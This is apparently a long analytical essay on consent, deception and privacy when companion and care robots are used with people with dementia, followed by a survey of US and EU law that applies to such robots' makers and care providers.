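Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, argues that people need some teaching as well as information, because even those without memory problems may struggle to understand a machine as unfamiliar as a carebot. A demonstration would probably help more than a longer consent form. For example, a person would learn more from watching the robot phone their daughter than from reading a paragraph about alerts.

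### Judging capacity one decision at a time

Capacity is specific to each decision, so a diagnosis of dementia doesn't settle whether someone can consent to a robot. A man with dementia may be sure that he doesn't want the robot in his bedroom but unable to follow an explanation of where the company stores recordings of his voice. An assessor should assess his capacity for each decision separately and consider the time of day, because he may do better at ten in the morning than at six in the evening. Tamir recommends reassessing people as their condition changes and asking for their own consent whenever they can give it.

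Tamir also discusses a sliding scale, on which riskier decisions require more capacity. Companionship and monitoring seem less risky than surgery, so modest capacity might be enough to consent to them. But a robot that looks and sounds human is harder to recognize as a robot, which might call for more capacity. Tamir points out that this requirement could be self-defeating, because people would have to recognize that the robot isn't human before they could consent to it.

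Seeking consent for each device separately avoids some of this difficulty. Agreeing to stroke a robot cat with no camera takes very little capacity, so someone may be able to decide about that even if they can't decide whether to let strangers watch them through a tablet, which takes much more.

If the man can't make a particular decision, someone with legal authority, such as a guardian, may be able to give proxy consent. That person should choose what he would have chosen, based on his values and anything he said earlier. Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues (2020) warn in *Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults* that relatives may instead choose a device for their own peace of mind. Even with proxy consent, others should seek his assent, or his own agreement to what is happening, which he can give or refuse without understanding every detail.

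### How researchers asked people with dementia

*Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia* (Otaka, Osawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which researchers showed three robots to 29 residents (average age 89) of two Japanese nursing homes. Residents rated 0 or 1 on a dementia scale from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) consented for themselves. For those rated 2 or 3, family members consented, and the researchers then explained the procedure to the residents in plain language and asked for their approval.

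A cut-off like this is easy to apply, but it measures how severe someone's dementia is, not whether they can make this decision. A resident rated 2 could well decide whether to hold a toy cat for 30 seconds, while one rated 1 might not understand that software would analyse a video of their face. Asking every resident for approval partly made up for this, because nobody took part with only a relative's consent.

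*Distributed agency in HRI* (Graf, Zarp-Falden and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a plant-watering robot in a Danish care home. Two researchers remotely controlled the robot in the common rooms on three days, and the team recorded 15 residents, almost all of whom had dementia. The residents' legal guardians had consented. Staff also told the residents about the study, but nobody could be certain how much the residents understood.

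The ethics committee advised the Danish team to treat a positive or neutral reaction to the robot as consent and a negative one as withdrawal. It reasoned that people with dementia find explicit yes-or-no decisions stressful. The home's managers also asked the researchers not to interview residents.

In *Let's make up a story* (Hsu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), sixteen people aged 71 to 91 at an American memory care facility made up stories with a small humanoid robot. The researchers introduced themselves, asked people whether they were excited to take part and whether the team could film them, and counted enthusiastic spoken answers as consent. They didn't ask anyone to explain the study back to them, because that could feel like an interrogation, and they acknowledge that they couldn't fully gauge what people understood.

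"Are you excited?" is a leading question, and a resident who answers "Oh yes, lovely" may mainly be pleased that a friendly student is visiting. But the robot's operator sat beside it, partly for ethical reasons, so participants could at least see that a person was controlling it.

These studies also took up very little of people's time. The Japanese residents spent less than five minutes with the robots, the American sessions averaged 16 minutes, and the Danish team planned an hour a day on each floor. Weak consent does less harm when sessions are short and somebody is watching for distress.

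### Reading a refusal from behaviour

Someone who can't explain an objection may still show it by pushing a robot away, leaving the room or hanging a tea towel over its camera. But a carer may mistake the towel for untidiness and remove it.

Counting a neutral reaction as consent is riskier, because apathy is common in dementia and a person who no longer reacts to much will not react to an unwelcome robot either. Graf and colleagues recorded 27 situations in which at least one resident could see the robot, and they observed no reaction in two of them. In three others, residents grabbed the robot roughly, and some tried to tip it over. They could have been refusing it or curious about how it worked. A nurse who knows the residents has the best chance of telling the difference.

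Software is unlikely to take over this job soon. Otaka and colleagues used a commercial program to read emotions from the residents' faces. It detected nothing usable in one of the 29 people and could analyse only 81% of the video frames that remained after the team excluded the failed recordings. The participants were sitting at a desk with a camera pointed at them, and reading faces would be far harder if people were walking around a dim living room.

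At home, the relative who chose the device and hopes it will work is often the one interpreting the older person's behaviour, and no ethics committee has set a rule for when to take the device away. Portacolone and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had guidance on seeking assent from people with cognitive impairment, but that there was none for introducing a companion device as a product. A relative could still borrow the researchers' method by writing down, before the robot arrives, which behaviours will count as a refusal. A specific rule, such as "If he covers it twice in a week, we put it away", makes it harder to explain away the behaviour later.

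### A pet with a person behind it

Portacolone and colleagues examined a product that makes consent especially difficult. It was a tablet that displayed a cartoon-like dog or cat and cost about $400 a month in the United States. Technicians in Latin America and the Philippines watched and listened through the tablet and typed replies that the pet spoke aloud. The technicians worked in shifts around the clock, and each could read a summary of earlier events before starting, but the user always saw the same pet.

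The pet introduced itself as "an avatar powered by a team of professionals", and a sticker on the tablet mentioned GPS tracking and audio and video streaming. Neither made it clear that a stranger was watching the user through the tablet. At a public seminar, the developer said the vagueness was "slightly on purpose" and left it to caregivers to decide how to explain the device. A provider who introduced it to clients said that staff would "dumb down the technology piece", and asked whether it mattered to a cognitively impaired person if they were talking to a live person or a computer.

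It plausibly matters, because people will undress or discuss their bank account in front of a pet but not in front of a stranger. A user who found and pressed the button to put the pet to sleep could also wrongly believe they were alone, because the device might still check on them while it appeared to be asleep.

The pet also reminded people about appointments, helped them with phone calls about bills and comforted them at night when they might otherwise have rung their children. Portacolone's evidence came from the seminar, interviews with two providers and press coverage, so it doesn't show what users believed about the pet.

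Portacolone and colleagues distinguish three ways in which such a device can deceive someone with cognitive impairment.

| What the person is wrong about | Example | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what operates it | He doesn't know that a technician is typing the pet's words. | Say so plainly, or show the technician on the screen. |
| Its feelings | The pet says "I love you". | Remove the line. |
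| What it is | She thinks a robot cat is a living cat. | Make it look like a robot. |

A device can avoid one of these and still involve another. The storytelling robot looked like a robot and its operator sat in view, but it called itself a friend and ended sessions by saying "This was fun for me." A robot cat that works automatically has no hidden operator, but its owner may still think it is alive.

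### Does comfort need a false belief?

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) argue in *In the hands of machines?* that comfort based on a mistake is not a real benefit, because most people want to be loved and not just to believe that they are. They also argue that a robot cannot care about anyone, because caring requires an understanding of suffering and death that only a creature with similar frailties could have. On their view, people who feel cared for by a robot must therefore be mistaken.

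To support this, Sparrow and Sparrow borrow the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give you convincing experiences of a much better life than your own, though none of it would be real. They think most people would refuse to swap their life for it. If so, a woman who wants to be loved doesn't get what she wants from a robot that only makes her feel loved. Anyone who gives her the robot to produce that feeling is manipulating her, even if they mean well. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, likewise argues that welfare has objective elements and can't be judged by happiness alone.

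The argument is doubtful where it claims that people who enjoy a robot must be wrong about it. People can respond emotionally to things they know aren't real, as children do with teddy bears and adults do with films. Sparrow and Sparrow acknowledge that people might just find a robot amusing, but they compare this to an interesting view from the window and doubt that it would do much lasting good. They also count unconscious reactions as part of the delusion, which makes their claim hard to disprove, because a man who says "I know it's a toy" and smiles at it anyway could still count as deceived.

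People also interpret the same robot differently. At one table in the Danish care home, a woman held out her hand to the robot as if she were coaxing a cat, while the man beside her blocked its path, apparently to see what it would do. Portacolone and colleagues suggest that some users who can still tell the difference may choose to blur it.

The argument is more convincing when applied to someone who really believes the robot is alive. Even then, it seems misplaced to appeal to a duty to see the world as it is. A person can't have a duty to do something their illness has made impossible, so any duty would fall on the people around them.

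Noel and Amanda Sharkey, a roboticist and a computer scientist, put more weight on consequences. In *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?* (2014), they grant that a robot may be able to hold someone's hand but say that it can't empathise. In later work, which Tamir summarises, they argue that deception is wrong when it does harm, for example by leading people to trust a robot's judgement too much or to use the robot in place of human care. On this view, a robot cat that calms a woman between visits may be acceptable, but it becomes a problem if her family visits less because she seems content.

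Tamir proposes allowing only as much deception as the person's well-being requires. This is a sensible limit, but somebody has to find out how much deception is necessary, and the manufacturer has a reason to overestimate it. Researchers could give some people a robot that says "I love you" and others the same robot without that line. If both groups are equally calm, the line isn't needed.

Hiding the operator is the hardest to justify, because knowing that a real person is there affects what people do in front of the device, and many might find it reassuring. Mistaking a robot cat for a real one is harder to prevent, since it can happen without anyone lying. If a woman asks whether her cat is alive, she wants to know and should get a true answer. If she never asks, her carers don't have to raise the subject, but they shouldn't tell her it is alive.

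### What older people and care staff think

Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, asked members of an online research panel in Oregon how comfortable they would be if they had dementia and their main supporter let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. The team analysed answers from 825 volunteers aged 25 to 88, with an average age of 64. Most (69.3%) were uncomfortable with the idea, and 68.7% doubted that a talking companion would make them feel less lonely.

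| | Aged 65 and over | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortable with being allowed to believe it is human | 73% | 64% |
| Doubt that it would make them less lonely | 76% | 58% |

The quarter of participants who reported memory problems were not detectably more or less comfortable than the rest. About 96% of the panel were white and 84% were highly confident with computers, so the percentages may not hold for older people in general. The question also covered only mistaking a machine for a human, and someone who would hate that might not mind mistaking a robot cat for a real one.

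Sparrow and Sparrow proposed a more demanding test, in which a representative group of older people would question experts, discuss robot care at length and then vote. The options would have to include realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from human carers, not just a robot or nothing. Nobody appears to have held such a poll.

Still, if seven in ten people dislike the idea, the safest default is not to deceive anyone who hasn't agreed to it in advance. People could record their preference while they are well, but it may later conflict with what makes them happy. Suppose a woman writes at 70 that she never wants to be fooled by a robot, but at 84 she is happiest with a robot cat on her lap that she takes for her old tabby. Her earlier wish is a good reason not to give her the cat. But if she already has it, taking it away would distress her for the sake of a principle she no longer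 remembers. It would be kinder to let her keep it, and carers could still respect her wish by never claiming that it is alive.

There is less research on what people with dementia think about this themselves. *Heartstrings and Hardware* (Abbasian and Ashar) describes a University of British Columbia study in which people with dementia and their relatives held LOVOT, a soft, wide-eyed robot. They reported joy and curiosity, but also some hesitation.

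*The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 22 staff and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Seven of the interviewees had used pet robots with residents. Most thought the robots looked realistic, and some considered this important for getting residents to accept them. In one home, a resident became so possessive of a robot that she wouldn't let anyone else hold it, although other residents thought it was real and wanted a turn. The home tried to get more robots. This might end the quarrel, but more residents would then believe they had a live animal.

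Other professionals, interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (2019), were less comfortable. One doctor worried that using robots amounted to deceiving people, and several participants thought a pet-shaped robot could deceive someone even if nobody claimed it was real. This conflicts with the view that a robot has to look like an animal to work, and the interviews can't show which is right. A trial could compare a lifelike robot cat with an equally soft robot that resembles no animal.

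### Asking again

Researchers often propose asking for consent repeatedly. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues, 2024) reviews 25 publications on robots that coach older people about their health, and recommends renewing consent regularly and reminding people how the technology works. Portacolone and colleagues recommend reminding users that they agreed to the device and can stop at any time. Neither team tested its recommendations.

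Researchers regularly remind participants with cognitive impairment that they are in a study, so it is at least practical for a trained person to remind them that a robot is a machine. Being open about how a robot works may not spoil people's enjoyment of it. In Hsu and colleagues' study, the operator sat next to the storytelling robot, and participants still asked it 119 questions and thanked it 44 times. But the study had no comparison group with a hidden operator, and politeness to a robot doesn't show that someone understands what it is.

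Reminders could also be cruel. A woman who believes her robot cat is alive may grieve when she hears that it isn't, forget, and grieve again at the next reminder. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) notes that human carers often tell people with dementia white lies or change the subject, and asks whether robots should do the same to limit distress. A flat battery can cause a similar shock. In AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’*, Koh said that some people thought a robot pet had died when its battery ran out.

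Reminders should therefore depend on the person and not run on a timer. Someone with mild impairment could hear one whenever the robot is about to record or share something, since a mistaken belief matters most then. If reminders start to upset the person, carers should stop the reminders and reconsider what the robot records, because the person can no longer protect their own privacy.

No study appears to have tested asking people with dementia for permission after a device is updated. Asking after every update, 13 to 17 times a year, would probably teach them to say yes without listening. It would be better to ask only when an update changes what the device is, what it records, who gets the information, what it does without asking or how to stop it. The new function should stay off until the person agrees, or until their proxy does if they can't understand the change.

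The evidence for **easy withdrawal** is mostly anecdotal. One user of the tablet pet complained that it was "like a nagging wife", but when offered the chance to have it removed, he kept it because it was helpful. Offering to take a device away can therefore strengthen consent without ending it. But removal can also hurt people. One nursing home resident screamed more after losing her RoBoHoN, so a gradual or temporary withdrawal may be kinder.

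It is harder to decide how to treat a single no. In an invented example, staff ask a man and a woman each month whether they want to keep their robots. The man likes his, but says no 5% of the time because he is tired or cross. The woman dislikes hers, but is so polite that she says no only 30% of the time. Each answer is independent of the others.

| Rule | Chance that he loses a robot he likes within two years | Chance that she gets rid of hers within six months |
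|---|---|---|
| One no removes the robot for good | 71% | 88% |
| A no switches it off, staff ask again the next day, and a second no removes it | 6% | 43% |

If staff had asked her only once, they would have had a 30% chance of learning that she objected. Both rules give them a better chance within six months, but under the stricter one they would probably take the man's robot away by mistake. Switching the robot off after the first no respects the woman's answer at once and gives the man a chance to change his mind. Staff can put a toy cat away for a week and then bring it back, but one no should be enough to remove a device that streams video to strangers, because leaving it in place does more harm than removing it by mistake.

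### Visitors and carers

The owner's consent doesn't cover anybody else in the room. The developer of the tablet pet said its staff had seen nearly everything that could happen in someone's home, so they must have seen a good deal about visitors too. In the storytelling study, cameras recorded the sessions, and other residents could wander in and listen while participants talked about their families and religious beliefs.

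A home care aide who dislikes being recorded can't ask the owner to turn the device off, or leave, as easily as a friend can, because doing either could put the aide's job at risk. One review, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes* (2024), describes staff who felt that robots were monitoring their work, and others who worried about residents' privacy because the humanoid robot Pepper has cameras in its forehead.

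Recording can also protect someone who is unable to report mistreatment. Providers told Portacolone and colleagues that the technicians could warn them about negligent aides. That is a serious benefit for a person with dementia who lives alone. It doesn't require secrecy, because an aide who knows about the camera has more reason to be careful. The agency could tell aides about the camera before their first shift, say who watches the footage, and let them pause recording while they wash or dress the client. Pausing would protect the client's dignity too, but neglect could go unseen while the camera is off. A log of these pauses would let the agency ask about unusually long ones.

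### After the owner dies

Sweatman's October 2026 report on companion robots describes a study with older people by Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary. Xie is investigating what should happen to a robot, and to the secrets and personal data it holds, after its owner dies. "We don't know the answers," she told Sweatman.

Relatives may want the recordings because they contain a parent's voice and stories, but the recordings may also reveal things the parent chose to hide. The woman who hid from her son that a neighbour helped her dress would probably not want him to find out from her assistant's files. The neighbour, who is still alive, may not want that either.

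Companies could also use recordings to imitate the dead. Berridge and colleagues mention an Alexa feature, demonstrated by Amazon, that can recreate a dead person's voice from audio clips. A grieving child might find the imitation comforting and know what it was, but a widow with dementia might think her husband was in the next room.

Owners could decide some of this when they set up the device. For instance, they could choose to keep the stories they record on purpose, delete everything else, and say whether anyone may copy their voice. If the owner never chose, the company could lock the data for a few months while relatives look for written wishes, and then delete it. Deleting it would lose some recordings the family would have treasured, but it would also protect secrets the owner can no longer ask anyone to keep.

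## What does the law require of makers and care providers?

A woman with a companion robot and the daughter who bought it can't inspect its software, so they depend partly on what the law requires of the manufacturer. Suppose the robot sits on a table, uses an LLM to talk, remembers earlier conversations, and reminds the woman to take her medicine at times that either of them enters in an app. In December 2026, this robot falls mostly under general rules on consumer products, personal data and AI. Much stricter rules would apply if it were a medical device. Whether it is one depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it to do.

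### When does the robot become a medical device?

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, but under its policy *General Wellness* (2026), it doesn't intend to check whether a low-risk wellness product is a device. In practice, the maker can sell such a product without registering it, notifying the FDA beforehand, running a medical-grade quality system or reporting injuries. The FDA adds that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

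A maker stays within this policy by limiting what the product does and what it claims. It may advertise help with relaxation, sleep or mental sharpness, but not treatment for an anxiety disorder. Ragusa and colleagues note that ElliQ, for example, is not intended to detect, diagnose, treat or triage illness. Such a disclaimer isn't enough, because the FDA also considers a product's advertising, user interface and functions. A robot that told its owner her heart rhythm was abnormal would fall outside the policy even with a disclaimer.

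The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes software that reminds people about medical appointments. Software that tracks medicines and gives "user-configured reminders" may be a medical device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements for it. "User-configured" describes a schedule the mother types in, but it fits less well if the LLM works out the schedule from a photograph of her prescription, because the software has then decided when she should take each tablet.

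The FDA notes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees ordinary household goods, generally has no authority over medical devices under its main consumer product law. A reminder tool that legally counts as a device could therefore be outside the commission's authority while the FDA chooses not to act, although the FDA could reverse that choice.

The European Union also starts from the maker's intended purpose. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), from the national regulators in the Medical Device Coordination Group, states that the risk of harm does not determine whether software is a medical device. A reminder to take epilepsy tablets therefore isn't a medical device just because missing one could be dangerous. Software that only stores or passes on information is also outside the definition, so a reminder that repeats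 a stored schedule probably is too. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Borderline Manual for Medical Devices* describes a similar case, in which regulators decided that temperature sensors that track whether patients wear a back brace aren't medical devices, partly because the brace works without them.

Adding a function could change the robot's status. Some of the entries below are inferences from the two sets of guidance, not official rulings.

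| Added function | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a doctor's visit without naming a disease or calling a reading abnormal | Can remain a wellness product | Probably not a medical device if the maker intends only general wellness |
| Stores prescribed tablets and releases them on a schedule that a health professional sets remotely | Medical device, class II, which the FDA must clear before sale | Depends on the medical purpose the maker states |
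| Listens to the owner's voice for signs of dementia | Medical device, because it screens for a disease | Medical device, probably class IIa or higher |
| Monitors heart rate and raises an alarm if it looks dangerous | Medical device | Medical device, probably class IIb |
| Works out an insulin dose | Medical device | Medical device, probably class IIb or III |

The example in the European guidance closest to a companion robot is software that adds dementia detection to a voice recording system already on sale. A talking robot already listens to its owner, so an update that adds dementia detection could turn part of it into a medical device. The maker has to assess whether each change does this. It can treat the detector as a separate module and leave the rest of the robot outside the medical rules, but it must show that the two work safely together. If the device is in class IIa or higher,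 an independent body also has to check it before sale.

The American rules for pill dispensers show what stricter regulation can involve. The FDA's *Remote Medication Management System* (2007) recommends tests that simulate three years of use. It also recommends that the dispenser identify medicines by their labels, log errors, warn the user if it fails to release a dose, and have a backup battery. The FDA recommends these measures because a software fault could cause a missed or wrong dose, which could lead to serious injury or death. A talking reminder can contribute to the same mistakes, but the guidance doesn't cover plain reminders, which fall into a different category.

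The FDA also recommends limiting patients' control so that nothing they enter affects the dosing schedule. This protects patients who might schedule a second dose by mistake. It would also stop patients from moving a dose to suit their plans that day without first reaching a health professional.

### What the EU AI Act requires now

The EU's AI Act applies in stages, whether or not a product is a medical device. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed some of the Act's rules, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the existing bans and most of the transparency duties kept their original start dates.

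| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 | Yes, for the maker and for a care provider that uses the robot |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| High-risk rules for listed uses | 2 December 2027 | Probably, if it reads emotions from a face or tone of voice |
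| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | If it becomes a medical device that needs an independent check |

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies only when several conditions are all met. The AI system must exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Its purpose or effect must be to materially distort someone's behaviour. The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

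A robot that repeatedly persuaded a confused owner to buy expensive upgrades could meet all of these conditions, even if the company hadn't intended that effect. A robot that tells its owner it has been waiting for her all day is a harder case. The remark may play on loneliness, but somebody would have to show that it materially changed what she did, such as making her stay at home, and that significant harm was at least likely. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

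According to an example in the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban, a robot meant to assist older people could break the law if it forced them into activities against their free choice and this seriously harmed their mental health. Ordinary reminders are far from this if the owner can refuse them, but a robot that kept prompting a distressed man every ten minutes would be closer.

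The disclosure duty is easier to meet. The maker must design the robot so that people know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first interact with it, though a notice given only then does little for someone who forgets it. An exception applies if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. A tabletop robot with a lamp for a head might qualify, but perhaps not if its owner has dementia. The Act's introductory text asks makers to take account of age and disability when a system is meant for older or disabled people, so a company selling to older people would be unwise to rely on the exception.

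### Who is the overseer at home?

The human oversight duty covers only high-risk systems, and the robot as sold probably isn't one. It could become high-risk if it inferred sadness from its owner's tone of voice, because the Act lists emotion recognition from biometric data as a high-risk use. Guessing her mood from her words alone probably wouldn't count.

The maker of a high-risk system must make oversight possible. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These abilities closely match the steps of noticing, understanding, judging and stopping a mistake. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

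Whether someone must be appointed to oversee the robot depends on who is using it. A care home would have to choose a trained overseer, and so would a home care agency that placed the robot with a client, although the agency's overseer might be miles away. Remote technicians like MoveCare's could do part of the job. But the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from this duty. If a daughter buys the robot for her mother, the maker must still build in the means of oversight, but nobody has to make sure that anyone in the family can use them.

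The two high-risk dates also have an exception. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Whether the exception continues to cover a robot updated as often as ElliQ would depend on which updates count as significant. The exception could also discourage a maker from fixing a poor design, because a large enough improvement would make the model subject to the full requirements.

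Care providers already have a duty relevant to oversight, which is to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, taking into account the people they use it on. The July amendment states that this doesn't require them to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* concludes that organisations now have less to prove, though the underlying duty remains. For a care home, a reasonable minimum would be to show staff on every shift how to stop the robot and where it sends its alerts.

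### New York and California

New York and California both passed laws on AI companions in 2025, largely because of concern about suicide and young people. Both laws also cover adults, so they can apply to robots for older people.

| As enacted | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| What counts as a companion | AI that simulates a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue | AI with human-like conversation that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
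| Notice that it isn't human | At the start, though not more than once a day, and every three hours in a continuing interaction | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled |
| Suicide and self-harm | The company needs a procedure for detecting and responding to warning signs | The company needs a procedure and must publish details of it |
| Who can enforce it | The state attorney general | People whom a violation has injured |

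The tabletop robot seems to meet New York's definition because it remembers its owner, talks about her life and may ask unprompted how she is feeling. California exempts stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to stir emotions. That exemption probably covers an old Alexa but not a robot sold as a companion.

California's test for when a company must give the notice protects people with dementia poorly. A reasonable person wouldn't mistake a talking lamp for a human, so the company may not have to give a notice even if a customer with dementia does. New York requires one regardless. Both notice requirements address the risk that users will mistake a machine for a person. They wouldn't have helped users of the tablet pet that Portacolone and colleagues studied, who needed to know that a person was operating it.

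### Cameras and monitoring in care homes

If the mother moves into a care home, the robot's camera and microphone may bring it under monitoring laws, which vary by state in the United States. Minnesota's law, in force since 2020, is among the more detailed. The resident must normally consent, and so must anyone who shares the room. A representative may consent instead only if a medical professional has found that the resident can't understand the decision and the resident hasn't objected. A spoken or visible refusal counts as an objection. Residents can also require that the device be off while they bathe or dress.

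This comes close to requiring the resident's assent. But Minnesota's law covers devices that people use to monitor a resident or the room. A robot kept only for company might fall outside it until the resident's daughter used its app to check whether her mother was out of bed. Texas also lets nursing home residents have cameras in their rooms and requires roommates' consent and a sign at the door.

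In the EU, a care home that uses the robot needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation for collecting residents' data, and information about their health has extra protection. A family's purely household use is mostly exempt, but the company that stores the recordings is not. The AI Act also bans using AI to infer workers' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so a care home couldn't use the robot just to check whether its nurses sound cheerful.

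In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, 5 million euros, partly for processing users' data without a proper legal basis. The case was not about older people, but the same data protection law protects their conversations.

### Rules for robots that move

A robot that moves around a home can also knock somebody over. The main international safety standard for personal care robots is ISO 13482, which is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Its 2014 edition addresses hazards such as collisions, instability, batteries and wrong decisions by the robot. It covers robots that move around and do tasks, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. A robot that stays on a table doesn't fit any of these types well.

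In the EU, a mobile robot would probably also count as machinery. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027. The July amendment moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Until it does, makers must still deal with ordinary mechanical dangers, but the specific requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will not be in place.

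Under the amended AI Act, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience don't qualify. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people. The maker of a care robot might describe its medicine reminder as a convenience, while a family might argue that its failure could put someone in hospital. This dispute matters only if the robot also belongs to a regulated product category, so it won't affect most tabletop companions.

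### Who answers for a wrong reminder or a missed alert?

Whoever made the mistake is usually responsible. The answers below apply general principles of negligence and product liability, but the details vary by country and by American state.

| What happened | Who probably answers first | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| A software update deletes the schedule and no reminder comes | The maker | A care agency ignored a warning about the fault |
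| The daughter enters 9 p.m. instead of 9 a.m. | The daughter, though her mother is unlikely to sue | The app made the error easy to make and hard to see |
| A doctor changes the dose and the agency managing the schedule doesn't update it | The care agency | The doctor's office never told the agency |
| The owner hears a correct reminder and ignores it | The owner, if she can decide for herself | An agency relied on the reminder although it knew she could no longer follow it |
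| The robot reports a fall and nobody responds | Whoever undertook to respond | The alert arrived hours late because of a fault |

The last case shows why families should decide in advance who will respond to an alert. A company that sells only notifications has promised less than one that sells a staffed call centre, and a daughter who agrees to receive alerts hasn't necessarily agreed to respond to them at night.

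A new EU Product Liability Directive will soon make claims against manufacturers easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, once each country has put it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product and can hold a maker liable for a defective update. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. This matters because the company holds the robot's log, which may be the only record of what the robot told someone. Robots already on the market remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

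Liability claims in the United States depend mostly on state law, and courts have not resolved when software counts as a product. The best-known case about an AI companion concerned a 14-year-old user of Character.AI who died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead, but the parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided who was responsible. Someone harmed by a wrong medicine reminder could cite that early ruling, but would still have to prove that the reminder was defective and caused the harm.

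Reports to regulators show little about how often such harm happens. The FDA's database entry for pill-dispensing systems shows one adverse-event report, from 2024. The FDA doesn't enforce the reporting duty for talking reminders, so that figure can't show whether they are equally safe.

### Would stricter rules help?

The best reason for stricter rules is that the current ones take little account of whether the user can notice a mistake. The FDA decides whether a wellness product is low risk by considering whether it pierces the skin, is an implant or uses a technology that could be dangerous without specific controls. None of these criteria concerns the user's memory, so the FDA treats a reminder product the same way whether its owner is a retired pharmacist or a woman who can't remember whether she has eaten breakfast. Competition between makers won't necessarily protect her either, since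 a customer who doesn't notice missed reminders won't complain about them or buy a better product.

Tamir thinks existing ethical frameworks are also inadequate for humanlike care robots and proposes a new one that includes accountability, transparency and privacy by design. But Tamir lists benefits that strict rules could delay, such as helping people stay in their own homes longer.

The obvious objection to extra testing is its cost. If it cost a manufacturer $1 million, that would add $10 per robot for a company making 100,000 robots, but $500 for one making 2,000, which is more than two-thirds of a year's ElliQ subscription. Small companies might give up, and their customers could be left with no reminder, which for some would be worse than an imperfect one.

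How much weight this deserves depends on how useful the robots are. Tamir describes research by James Wright in a Japanese care home, where robots failed to save labour and gave staff new work looking after the machines. Keeping a robot off the market does little harm if the robot brings little benefit. It does more harm if the robot's reminders would get someone to take a heart medicine she would otherwise forget, and a good rule would distinguish between the two cases.

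Some requirements would protect people without the expense of full medical regulation. The law could require makers to ensure that a robot gives an audible warning when it can't deliver reminders, keeps a log the family can read, and asks before an update adds a new kind of action. The FDA already recommends warnings and logs for pill dispensers. Requiring them for talking reminders would address the failures that older people are least able to detect, without the need for a clinical trial.

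Stricter rules could still make a robot less helpful if companies leave out useful functions to avoid having their products regulated as medical devices. Suppose a robot's software could recognise that its owner's speech had become slurred, a possible sign of a stroke. An alert telling her to call an ambulance would recommend specific medical action, which takes a product outside the FDA's wellness policy. A cautious company might leave the function out, even though the owner could need help within minutes.
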